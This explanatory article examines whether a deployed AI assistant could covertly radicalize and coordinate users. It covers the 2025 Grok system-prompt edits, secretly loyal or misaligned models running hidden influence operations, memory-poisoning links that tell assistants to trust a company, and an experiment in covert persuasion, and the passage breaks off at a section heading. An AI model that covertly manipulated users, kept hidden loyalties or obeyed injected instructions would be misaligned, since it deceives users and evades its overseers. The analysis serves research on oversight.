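# Could a deployed AI assistant covertly radicalize and coordinate many users at once?

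## What the threat consists of

An AI assistant is a program that converses with people in ordinary language and helps them write, look things up, make decisions and, increasingly, carry out tasks online. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce replies from enormous amounts of text. The best-known assistant is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Claude, from its competitor Anthropic, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, work in much the same way. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in late September, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users.

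A newspaper or television channel of that reach shows everyone much the same thing, so its critics see it too. An assistant writes a separate reply to each user, and normally nobody else reads it. The threat is that someone who controls an assistant, or a model that has acquired an aim of its own, could use those private conversations to make people dependent, move them toward extreme views and get them to act together without their knowing it. Nobody has documented a campaign that did all of this. It would have to get through six steps:

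1. Someone, or the model itself, gains control over what the assistant tells a large number of people.
2. Some of those people grow attached to the assistant and come to rely on it.
3. Some of the attached users come to believe that extreme acts for a cause are justified.
4. Some of these believers become willing to take part.
5. The willing act toward one end, at the same time or in matching roles.
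6. All the while, the purpose stays hidden from the users and from anyone who could stop it.

A campaign that stalled at the third step would still have done harm, possibly a lot, but it would have changed opinions without creating a movement. Mobilization means getting people to act for a cause, including people who already agreed with it. A campaign can therefore skip persuasion by looking for those people, but it can then recruit only from them.

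### Who could be in control

An AI assistant has a provider and an operator. The provider trains the model and serves it to the public or to other businesses. The operator sets the assistant's instructions and runs it for users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a bank or a dating service may build its assistant on a rented model. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published account of how it wants its model to behave, Askell and Carlsmith similarly distinguish between Anthropic, the operators who build on its model, and users.

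An operator influences the model mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. Changing it can affect every conversation at once. In May 2025, for example, Grok began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Anthropic publishes its system prompts but other laboratories keep theirs private, and such prompts can change quickly.

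The second lever is memory, meaning whatever an assistant retains about a user between conversations, such as a divorce, a job loss or a political complaint. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that commercial chatbots use earlier conversations to personalize their replies, which could increase trust and therefore persuasiveness. The third lever, which only the provider has, is the training that shapes how the model behaves under any instructions.

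The simplest case to describe is a provider or operator acting deliberately. An operator can rewrite the system prompt and use whatever memory its service keeps, but it reaches only its own customers and has to get past a provider that may be watching for misuse. A provider has all three levers and also holds the records that would show what it had done. One check on a provider is its own published policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, prohibits using them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. This constrains a company that intends to comply and gives outsiders a standard to hold it to, but it wouldn't stop a company that had decided to cheat or an employee who never agreed with the policy.

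That employee is one of the tamperers, the insiders and outsiders who alter an assistant without its provider's knowledge. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes the most ambitious form of tampering, a secretly loyal model that advances the interests of a specific actor, such as a hostile state or a company executive, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and the resulting models can pass tests that examine only their replies. Planting a loyalty is therefore feasible, but these demonstrations don't show whether anyone could plant one in a leading commercial assistant and have it radicalize people competently. The paper also mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering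 some politically sensitive questions. An outside observer can tell whom such a habit favours, but can learn little from it about who put it there, if anyone did.

Tamperers differ widely in how much access they have. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, ranks company leaders and state actors as the most worrying. Senior executives and technical leads have direct access to the training systems and can get around security and monitoring. According to the essay, several states will probably soon have covert insiders at the leading companies. An ordinary intruder has less access and less time. If someone plants a loyalty nine months into a year-long training run, the remaining three months of training may remove it.

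The last possible source of the threat is the model itself. Training is imprecise and can leave a model with an objective that nobody chose. Askell and Carlsmith write that a given version of Claude, Anthropic's own model, "could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views". *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, another LessWrong essay, lists alien values and misinterpreted concepts among the motives that can arise by accident in this way. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of behaviours to test models for, includes influence operations, in which a model builds trust and shapes perceptions over extended interactions to gain autonomy or advance aims that its operator does not share. Its example is a model that talks executives out of safety measures, and mass radicalization would be a large step beyond that.

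A model with a hidden objective takes part in every conversation, which no human culprit could do, but by default it cannot rewrite its own system prompt or switch off the provider's monitoring. Its many running copies may be unable to communicate with one another, in which case any common plan would have to come from their identical training. The problem might also extend beyond one company. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that accidental misalignment could well affect several companies' models for the same underlying reasons, whereas a planted loyalty is unlikely to appear at several companies at once, since one culprit would have to penetrate them all.

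### Dependence and covert influence

Dependence here means relying on an assistant for comfort, judgment or company and finding it hard to stop. Frequent use alone does not qualify. An accountant who checks formulas with an assistant forty times a day could switch to a different one tomorrow, but someone who asks it every night whether their friends really like them might not be able to.

Influence is covert when its purpose or source is hidden from the person influenced. A campaign advertisement is open influence, however slanted it is. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) follows a stricter philosophical tradition, in which the hidden influence must also exploit some vulnerability and lead people away from rational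 thinking. The broader definition suits this threat better, because an assistant that gave sound arguments and true facts, but chose them all to favor one side on a hidden party's orders, would still deceive its users about what they were dealing with.

Users may be less guarded with an AI assistant than with a human advocate. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so are less resistant to views they do not hold. The paper also reports that users gave higher ratings to conversations that could pull them away from reality or their own values than to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant. If so, a provider that monitored only satisfaction scores could miss a radicalization campaign.

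### Opinion and action

The third and fourth steps are easy to confuse, and much of the research on terrorism treated them as one for some years after September 11, 2001. In one well-known model, a person climbs a staircase floor by floor, from a sense of injustice to violence. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) replaced the staircase with two separate pyramids.

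The base of the opinion pyramid is people who do not care about a cause. Above them are sympathizers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top those who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through activists who stay within the law and radicals who break it, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid. Radicalization of opinion is movement up the first pyramid and radicalization of action is movement up the second, and neither guarantees the other.

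McCauley and Moskalenko conclude from figures on jihadist terrorism that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Polls suggested that about 50,000 adults in each of the United States and Britain thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was at least sometimes justified; those who acted numbered perhaps in the hundreds. The estimate rests on two rough counts for one cause, so it is not a general law. If anything, it overstates how often radical ideas lead to action, because some of the people who acted never held those ideas. They followed a friend or a lover into the group, wanted status or excitement, or drifted in through a series of small steps.

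An assistant might change a million minds and produce very few recruits. It might also recruit people it had hardly persuaded of anything, by offering them companionship and a role to play. This is more likely with people who have just lost a job, a partner or a home, since such losses make both offers more appealing. Opportunity also matters. Humam al-Balawi, who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, had preached jihad online for months but did not act on it until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

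*Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) supports its model by citing questionnaire studies in which willingness to take legal political action and willingness to break the law behave as separate dimensions. If an assistant got many users to sign petitions, that would therefore be little evidence that it could get any of them to commit a crime.

### From users to participants

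The expected number of participants is the number of users multiplied by the share that passes each step:

participants = N × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅ × s₆

N is the number of users, and each s is the fraction of people remaining after the previous step who pass the next. Concealment, s₆, works better as a probability, because discovery would tend to end the campaign for everybody at once. The table uses OpenAI's 1.2 billion users for N and the one-in-a-hundred ratio above for willingness to act, but the other shares are invented.

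| Step | Share that passes | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Control | all | 1,200,000,000 |
| Attachment | 1 in 100 | 12,000,000 |
| Change of belief | 1 in 100 | 120,000 |
| Willingness to act | 1 in 100 | 1,200 |
| Coordination | 1 in 10 | 120 |
| Concealment | 1 in 2 | 60 on average |

The average of 60 comes from an even chance of 120 participants or none. Even 120 participants would be only one user in ten million, a rate that would be negligible for almost any other product. The argument from scale is that 120 people carrying out a violent plan together would still be a national emergency.

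The average depends heavily on the assumed shares. It would fall below one person if the shares for attachment, belief, willingness and coordination were each a third of what the table assumes, and rise to nearly 5,000 if each were three times as large. Nobody knows any of these shares to within a factor of three, so the formula is of little use as a forecast. It does show where a measurement would matter most, and if any one share is zero, the product is zero however many users there are.

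The same people may be susceptible to more than one step of radicalization. If one user in a hundred is prone to attachment and one in a hundred is open to extreme beliefs, one in ten thousand has both traits when the two are unrelated. If both occur in the same lonely people, the figure is one in a hundred, and multiplying population averages would understate the share of users at risk a hundredfold.

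But reaching more users makes the campaign harder to conceal. Suppose each attached user has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing something wrong and getting a journalist or regulator to listen. With 12 million attached users, the chance that none of them does is about six in a million. With 120,000, it is 89 percent. A culprit would therefore have reason to leave most users alone. The planted loyalties that Kwon and colleagues study could allow for this. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes them as ranging from loyalties activated by a fixed trigger to ones that depend on the model's own continuous reading of the context. But a narrower campaign has fewer people to draw on, and a model that misjudged its targets would still risk being exposed by them.

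### The average user and the susceptible few

Experiments on persuasion mostly report how far the average participant's views shifted, often in standard deviations, which measure how widely people normally differ. Suppose the men in a town average 175 centimetres tall, with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. If every man grew by 7 millimetres, the average would rise by 0.1 standard deviations, and hardly anyone would notice.

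A change in percentage points is a change in the share of people above a threshold. If men's heights in a town follow the usual bell curve, a slight rise in the average could increase the share taller than 182 centimetres from about 16 percent to a little over 18 percent, or by some 2.5 percentage points. Velez and colleagues had an assistant argue covertly with its users for eight weeks. The effect was 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for one openly persuasive conversation. Equivalent shifts in the men's average height would be about a quarter of a centimetre and two and a half centimetres.

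A shift in average height too small for anyone to notice can still have a large proportional effect on the number of very tall men. Before the men grew, about 32 in a million were taller than 203 centimetres. Afterwards about 48 are, a 50% increase. There is not much reason to think opinions behave like heights, but if they did, a weak average effect could noticeably enlarge the small group that condones violence. Extreme views may not follow a bell curve at all, and an argument that slightly shifts a moderate's views may have no effect on someone close to the extreme, or may annoy them.

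The opposite case is harder to detect. An assistant might have no effect on 9,999 users in 10,000 and move the last one by three standard deviations. The average shift would be 0.0003 standard deviations, far too small for any experiment of ordinary size to pick up. A sample of 3,000 participants would most likely include no such person, while 1.2 billion users would include 120,000. A small average effect is thus good evidence against the mass conversion of ordinary users but weak evidence about the rare users who are strongly affected. To learn about them, researchers have to start from people already affected or search records of millions of conversations.

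## Grok's altered instructions in May 2025

Users of X, the social network that xAI owns, can question Grok by mentioning it in a post, and its reply appears publicly underneath. On 13 May 2025 Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. The person who originally posted it said each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* recounts that when users asked Grok whether that was true, it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Musk has often promoted the claim that white South African farmers are the victims of a genocide. Journalists, courts and human rights groups dispute it.

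At about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt behind those public replies. xAI said the change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. That Wednesday, people who asked about a streaming service's new name, cuts to Medicaid or a baseball pitcher's salary got remarks about "white genocide" and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". When users complained, Grok apologized and then brought up the same subjects again.

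Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the *New York Times*, first documented the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* reports that the network's journalists got the same behaviour from several accounts, so one user's history or a faked screenshot could not explain it. SiliconANGLE's *XAI's chatbot Grok just went on the fritz* (2025) was online by 9:51 p.m. Eastern time, less than sixteen hours after the edit. The off-topic replies stopped that evening, and most disappeared from X, according to International Business Times' *Musk's AI Blames CEO After Glitch*.

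On Thursday, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suspects this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly also included an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts in general. xAI did not confirm a connection.

xAI explained itself that evening. It called the edit unauthorized, said that someone had got around its review process, and named nobody. Gizmodo suspects Musk, but concedes that it has no proof and that employees may have acted to please him. Grok offered explanations of its own, telling one user that a "rogue employee" was to blame, but a chatbot can invent a story about its instructions as easily as about anything else. So the public does not know whether this was tampering by an insider or a decision by the provider's owner.

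The company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change. It said it would add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and would keep a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

### What became of the promises

This was the second such edit in three months. In February 2025 users had found an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI undid the change and blamed it on a recruit from OpenAI who hadn't yet absorbed the company's culture. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

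xAI did begin publishing its prompts, and the first serious test came within two months. In July 2025 Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts and started calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed an instruction from the system prompt, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported, and later published an explanation. Part of the blame, it said, lay with a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. But the programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public saw only what somebody at the company had remembered, or chosen, to post. Other edits from the same month are there. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces some of them as an example of how fast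 a company can rewrite a prompt without its users seeing anything.

By 2026, xAI's public record of Grok's system prompts was out of date, so it could not reveal edits made since its last update. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies with evidence up to 3 June, dates that update to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, also listed the last change as six months old. Seven of the nine companies published no system prompts at all, so even an outdated record was more than most offered.

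The other two promises are harder to check from outside. In the risk framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) lists insiders among the threats it guards against and describes access controls and real-time monitoring, some of it meant to prevent theft of the model. The framework does not mention published prompts, review of prompt changes or a team on duty day and night, though xAI may still do these things. Some indirect evidence suggests that monitoring was weak. At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it watched Grok's public exchanges on X and responded rapidly to risks. In January, users made sexualized images of women and girls with Grok on a scale that one campaigner, quoted by The New York Times (2026), called industrial. A monitoring team might have seen this and lacked the authority to stop it, but that would not be reassuring either. The Future of Life Institute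 found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Another of the company's public records lapsed in the same period. Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, used to show its edits in a live feed. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found that the feed had stopped working between mid-January and early March. The site's logs had also begun to list some edits as rejected even though their text seemed to be in the articles. DiResta and Robertson do not know why, and neglect would explain it as well as concealment would. In either case, the log is a poor safeguard against xAI because xAI can let it lapse without notice.

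### Why one edit reaches everyone, and what it cannot do

A language model retains nothing between one reply and the next. For each reply, the operator's software combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message into a single text, which the model continues. All conversations in a product can draw on the same system prompt. Changing that prompt changes the start of every text the model receives from then on, with no retraining and nothing for users to install. Restoring the old wording works just as fast. *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, an article by computer scientists in The News Minute, notes that independent researchers obtained similar replies by placing an instruction of this kind before their questions.

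"Everyone" here means everyone who uses one product. xAI has separate prompts for the bot on X, the chat assistant on its own website, and businesses that pay to use the model. In its May statement, xAI mentioned only the bot on X, so people who used Grok elsewhere probably noticed nothing.

A product's system prompt can set what the model asserts, which sources it treats as unreliable, what subjects it raises and what character it plays. Operators sometimes slant these prompts on purpose. The social network Gab did so for its chatbot Arya, and xAI did so for a conspiracy theorist character that Grok users can select. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that the character's prompt included instructions to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

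Whoever edits a system prompt controls its wording but has much less control over how the model applies it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR after the July posts, "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts." A sentence meant for one topic can affect answers on others, as may have happened with Grok's answers about the Holocaust. Any colleague with access can also read the prompt, since it is written in ordinary prose.

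Someone who alters training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. They might filter the material it learns from, or reward the replies they prefer until the model produces more of them. This takes computing power, expertise and usually weeks of work, but the change carries over into every product built on the model, including those whose system prompts other businesses write. The change isn't written as a sentence that a colleague could find or delete, and outsiders have to infer it from the model's behaviour, as audits for planted objectives try to do.

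Developers can also change a finished model's behavior by altering its internal activity. In 2024 Anthropic located the part of Claude's internal activity that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic did this openly as a demonstration. The result was at least as conspicuous as Grok's repeated references to South Africa, so a more technical method does not by itself make the influence subtler.

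Some of Grok's leanings seem not to come from its prompt. The Decoder reported that in tests in April 2025 Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI had withdrawn the February instruction and said the prompt was unchanged. In July, users caught a new version, Grok 4, searching for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* gives Willison's explanation that the model "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and treats his views as a guide to its own. If he is right, the behavior may have been unintended.

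*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the first test question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34 percent of strongly liberal users. Grok was the only system in the study whose later answers about gun control mirrored the user's identity on abortion. A targeted campaign would need to infer a person's politics from one subject and use that on another, though Grok was reflecting users' views back at them rather than steering them toward new ones. The study could not establish whether xAI intended these changes, and nobody can rerun the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available.

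### The outsider's route

People with no access to an assistant's prompt or training can still try to influence it through its memory. In February 2026 Microsoft described how companies were doing this to promote their products. The companies' websites had a button that sent the visitor's AI assistant a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, the note stayed in its memory and could bias its advice weeks later.

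Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 distinct instructions of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available. The true number of companies is presumably higher, since the researchers looked only at links in email.

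But these are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce the behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. The outsider also has to get each user to click, whereas the person who edited Grok's prompt reached all of the bot's users at once. Most assistants also let users view and delete what is in their memory, which most companies don't allow with a system prompt.

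The method looks weak for radicalization. A single stored sentence can get an assistant to prefer one invoicing program, but leading a person toward violence would take a long series of conversations, and the assistant's training would presumably make it resist. Microsoft's findings do show that ordinary firms will covertly bias other people's assistants for small rewards.

### Whether a quieter edit would have come to light

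The May edit was exposed largely by luck. Because the replies were public, a reporter could read hundreds of them and see the pattern, whereas in private chats each user would have seen one strange answer. The replies were also absurdly off topic. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Euronews (2025) that someone seemed to have hard-coded the answer and made an error, so that it came up far more often than intended. If she is right, the intended version would have appeared mainly when people asked about South Africa, and it would have looked like ordinary bias.

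Something close to that happened two months later. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his preoccupations (WBUR, 2025). The reply was fluent and on topic, and someone who saw only that reply would have had no reason to suspect anything. It drew attention because Musk had announced the change publicly.

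Gradual changes take longer to detect. The *New York Times* measured them by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). The analysis came out around the start of September, so a full account of the gradual changes took weeks, while the crude edit was public within a day. The method also requires knowing the old prompts, so nobody can repeat it for a prompt that xAI has kept secret.

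The same analysis is also somewhat reassuring. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, while Musk was complaining in public that Grok was too "woke". xAI could rewrite the prompt at any time, and its owner wanted a particular result, but the results were mixed. If moving survey answers in one direction was this hard, guiding users toward extremism over months without blunders like those of May and July would have been much harder. However, this evidence is about models from 2025, and later models probably follow instructions, including bad ones, more exactly.

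The known cases of tampering are only the ones somebody noticed, so the quick discovery in May can't be used to estimate how often tampering is detected. Nobody measured whether Grok's replies changed readers' minds. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a subtler instruction barely changed users' opinions, is better evidence on that question.

The May edit was live for less than a day. A radicalization campaign would also have to keep its instruction in place for months, in a file that colleagues open whenever they fix something else, so an employee acting in secret would run a serious risk of exposure. The risk would be much lower for an owner whose staff knew and went along with it.

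## An eight-week experiment in covert persuasion

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, let more than 3,000 American voters get used to it, and then had it covertly try to persuade some of them for eight weeks. Unlike the Grok case, their experiment included a matching group of people who used an unaltered assistant. No other study comes as close to testing whether a hidden instruction can change people's beliefs in ordinary use.

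### How the experiment worked

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The study's assistant looked and worked much like a commercial one. It could search the web, read files and talk aloud, and it ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of the information it had about them. For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks, such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

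In early August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. The first group, of 1,106, kept using the unaltered assistant. For the second, of 1,422, they added a confidential instruction to the assistant's system prompt to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The remaining 632 used the unaltered assistant for the eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

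The covert instruction was mild. The assistant was to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to jobs, money, taxes or a similar topic.

The researchers picked basic income to give this instruction a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It also fits into everyday talk about work and bills more easily than gun policy does. An AI company might also want to influence people's views on it. A nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied basic income as a response to jobs lost to AI.

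### What eight weeks achieved

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, toward the side the assistant argued. The effect of the single open conversation was 0.36 standard deviations, or half a point. Given the margin of error, the true covert effect could be anywhere from zero to 0.069, twice the estimate. The covert effect passed the researchers' preregistered test, which counted only movement in the intended direction.

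One of the three questions also appeared in a weekly survey. The weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, none of them distinguishable from zero, with no clear upward trend. The extra weeks did not visibly help the assistant persuade people in this experiment, even though having months or years to work on someone is supposed to be its great advantage over a leaflet or a canvasser.

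The tenfold gap between 0.034 and 0.36 exaggerates the advantage of the open conversation, though, because the researchers measured that conversation's effect within minutes, whereas by the final survey a user might have read the last covert mention weeks earlier. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went back to people who had argued about policy with an AI five to ten months before and found that the effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. If the 0.36 shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.05, close to the covert result. The covert effect would presumably shrink too, but nobody knows by how much. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the effect was so small.

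Some of their other data also suggest that the effect fades. Within 24 hours of the survey, about a quarter of the final respondents had written something that could have led to the topic of basic income, and the covert effect among them was 0.099. Among those who had done so within seven days, it was 0.059. This comparison is only suggestive, because respondents chose what to talk about. A pilot before the main experiment gives cleaner evidence. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant and randomly gave some of them a version instructed to stress social media's benefits for mental health, while the rest got a balanced version. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

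The weekly results may have stayed flat because the effect of each mention faded. Users in the covert group had on average 2.2 conversations that mentioned basic income, or about one every three and a half weeks. If the effect fades at about the rate seen in the pilot, much of it is gone before the next mention. Running such a campaign for a year would then achieve little more than running it for two months.

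### Why the effect was so small

The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, because most gave it no opportunity to do so. After five weeks, one in three people in the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, only 60 percent of the group had seen basic income mentioned by the end of the experiment. The researchers estimate that reaching 60 percent would have taken 11 more weeks without those changes.

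This subject was chosen because it would come up often. Economic problems featured in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. An extremist cause would presumably come up even less often, at least with the average user. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more than persuasive skill.

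Rarity is only part of the explanation. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people whose assistant had argued the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by that increase gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among the people the persuasion reached, less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

The rest is probably because the assistant said so little. It wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. At 2.2 mentions each, users in the covert group read roughly 120 words on the subject in eight weeks. The models were capable of more persuasion than this. In a separate test, a single conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

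More mentions did not obviously help either. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict who would offer the most openings for persuasion. The top third went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in people with more predicted openings. That estimate is imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from repetition.

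### What users noticed

Even this restrained instruction slightly changed how people saw the assistant. Compared with people whose assistant was unaltered, the covert group agreed slightly more that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 each). Each difference was about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers added these questions late in the experiment and treat the answers as exploratory.

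Neither participants' trust in the assistant nor their use of it fell. The usage figures are weak evidence, since the researchers paid participants $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, which gave anyone who was merely irritated a reason to stay. The answers about trust are stronger evidence, and they suggest that people can sense a slant in an assistant and go on trusting it about as much as before.

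Anyone who wanted a bigger effect would have to let the assistant argue at greater length or raise the subject more often, and users would notice. They rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one for trying to persuade them, twelve times the difference that the covert instruction made. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers for very little persuasion. That risk would deter a company that cares about revenue, but it would matter less to an insider working for a foreign government, who loses nothing when subscribers leave. More suspicious users would still increase the insider's chances of being exposed.

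### Which way the experiment errs

Several features of the design probably made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. Opinions on basic income are weakly held, and the researchers expect smaller effects on polarized issues or in a heated election. They also paid people to keep talking and nudged them toward economic topics.

Other features worked in the opposite direction. The instruction was deliberately mild and was given only through the system prompt, whereas a provider could also train a model to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when the persuasion began, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive material. A provider could also promote a general outlook instead of a single policy. That would give it far more opportunities to persuade, but the slant would show up in answers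 on many subjects, where an outside audit could look for it.

The small result fits the little that is known about persuasion outside experiments. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) had already argued that turning persuasive ability into real influence might be hard. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds many studies in which AI out-argues people, but no evidence that it is doing so in the real world. A successful covert campaign would go undetected, so a controlled experiment is stronger evidence here than the absence of known cases.

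### What a small shift could do at the extremes

A shift in opinion too small to notice could still enlarge the group at the extreme if it moved everyone by the same amount, as with the men's heights earlier. Suppose opinions about some violent cause follow a bell curve, and count as extreme anyone more than three standard deviations from the average on the violent side, which is 0.135 percent of people. The table shows what happens when the whole curve moves.

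| Shift of the whole curve | Share beyond three standard deviations | Extra people per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135% | 0 |
| 0.034 (covert, best estimate) | 0.151% | about 1,600 |
| 0.069 (covert, top of the margin of error) | 0.169% | about 3,400 |
| 0.36 (one open conversation, measured at once) | 0.415% | about 28,000 |

The best estimate raises the number of extremists by 12 percent. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 190,000 people.

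The 1,600 people who crossed the line have hardly changed, since each was already within 0.034 standard deviations of it. If one in a hundred of them went on to act, the ratio McCauley and Moskalenko found for jihadist terrorism, that would be 16 people per 10 million users. This estimate is probably too high, because people who have only just crossed the line seem less likely to act than those far beyond it.

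We can't tell from the experiment whether the whole distribution of views would shift. One standard deviation was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale and the average answer was near the middle, so nobody could score even two standard deviations from the average. Within that range, the covert effect did not differ detectably between people with mild and strong views, but the uncertainty in that comparison was larger than the effect itself.

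Velez and colleagues also did not test pushing people further the way they already lean, as a radicalizer would. Their assistant argued against what each person already thought, so strong supporters and strong opponents were both under pressure to moderate. Pushing people further might be easier, because they tend to welcome arguments for their own side, or harder, because they have heard most of those arguments before.

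Basic income is also a long way from extremism. Someone can come to support monthly payments without giving up friends or overcoming an aversion to killing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied something closer to fringe belief. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and models instructed to argue for the theory raised average belief in it. Later corrections reversed the effect, and one of the models, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to make the case. So a model can move undecided people some way toward a fringe claim once they are discussing it, but believing a conspiracy theory is not the same as approving of violence.

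### When the user has already raised the subject

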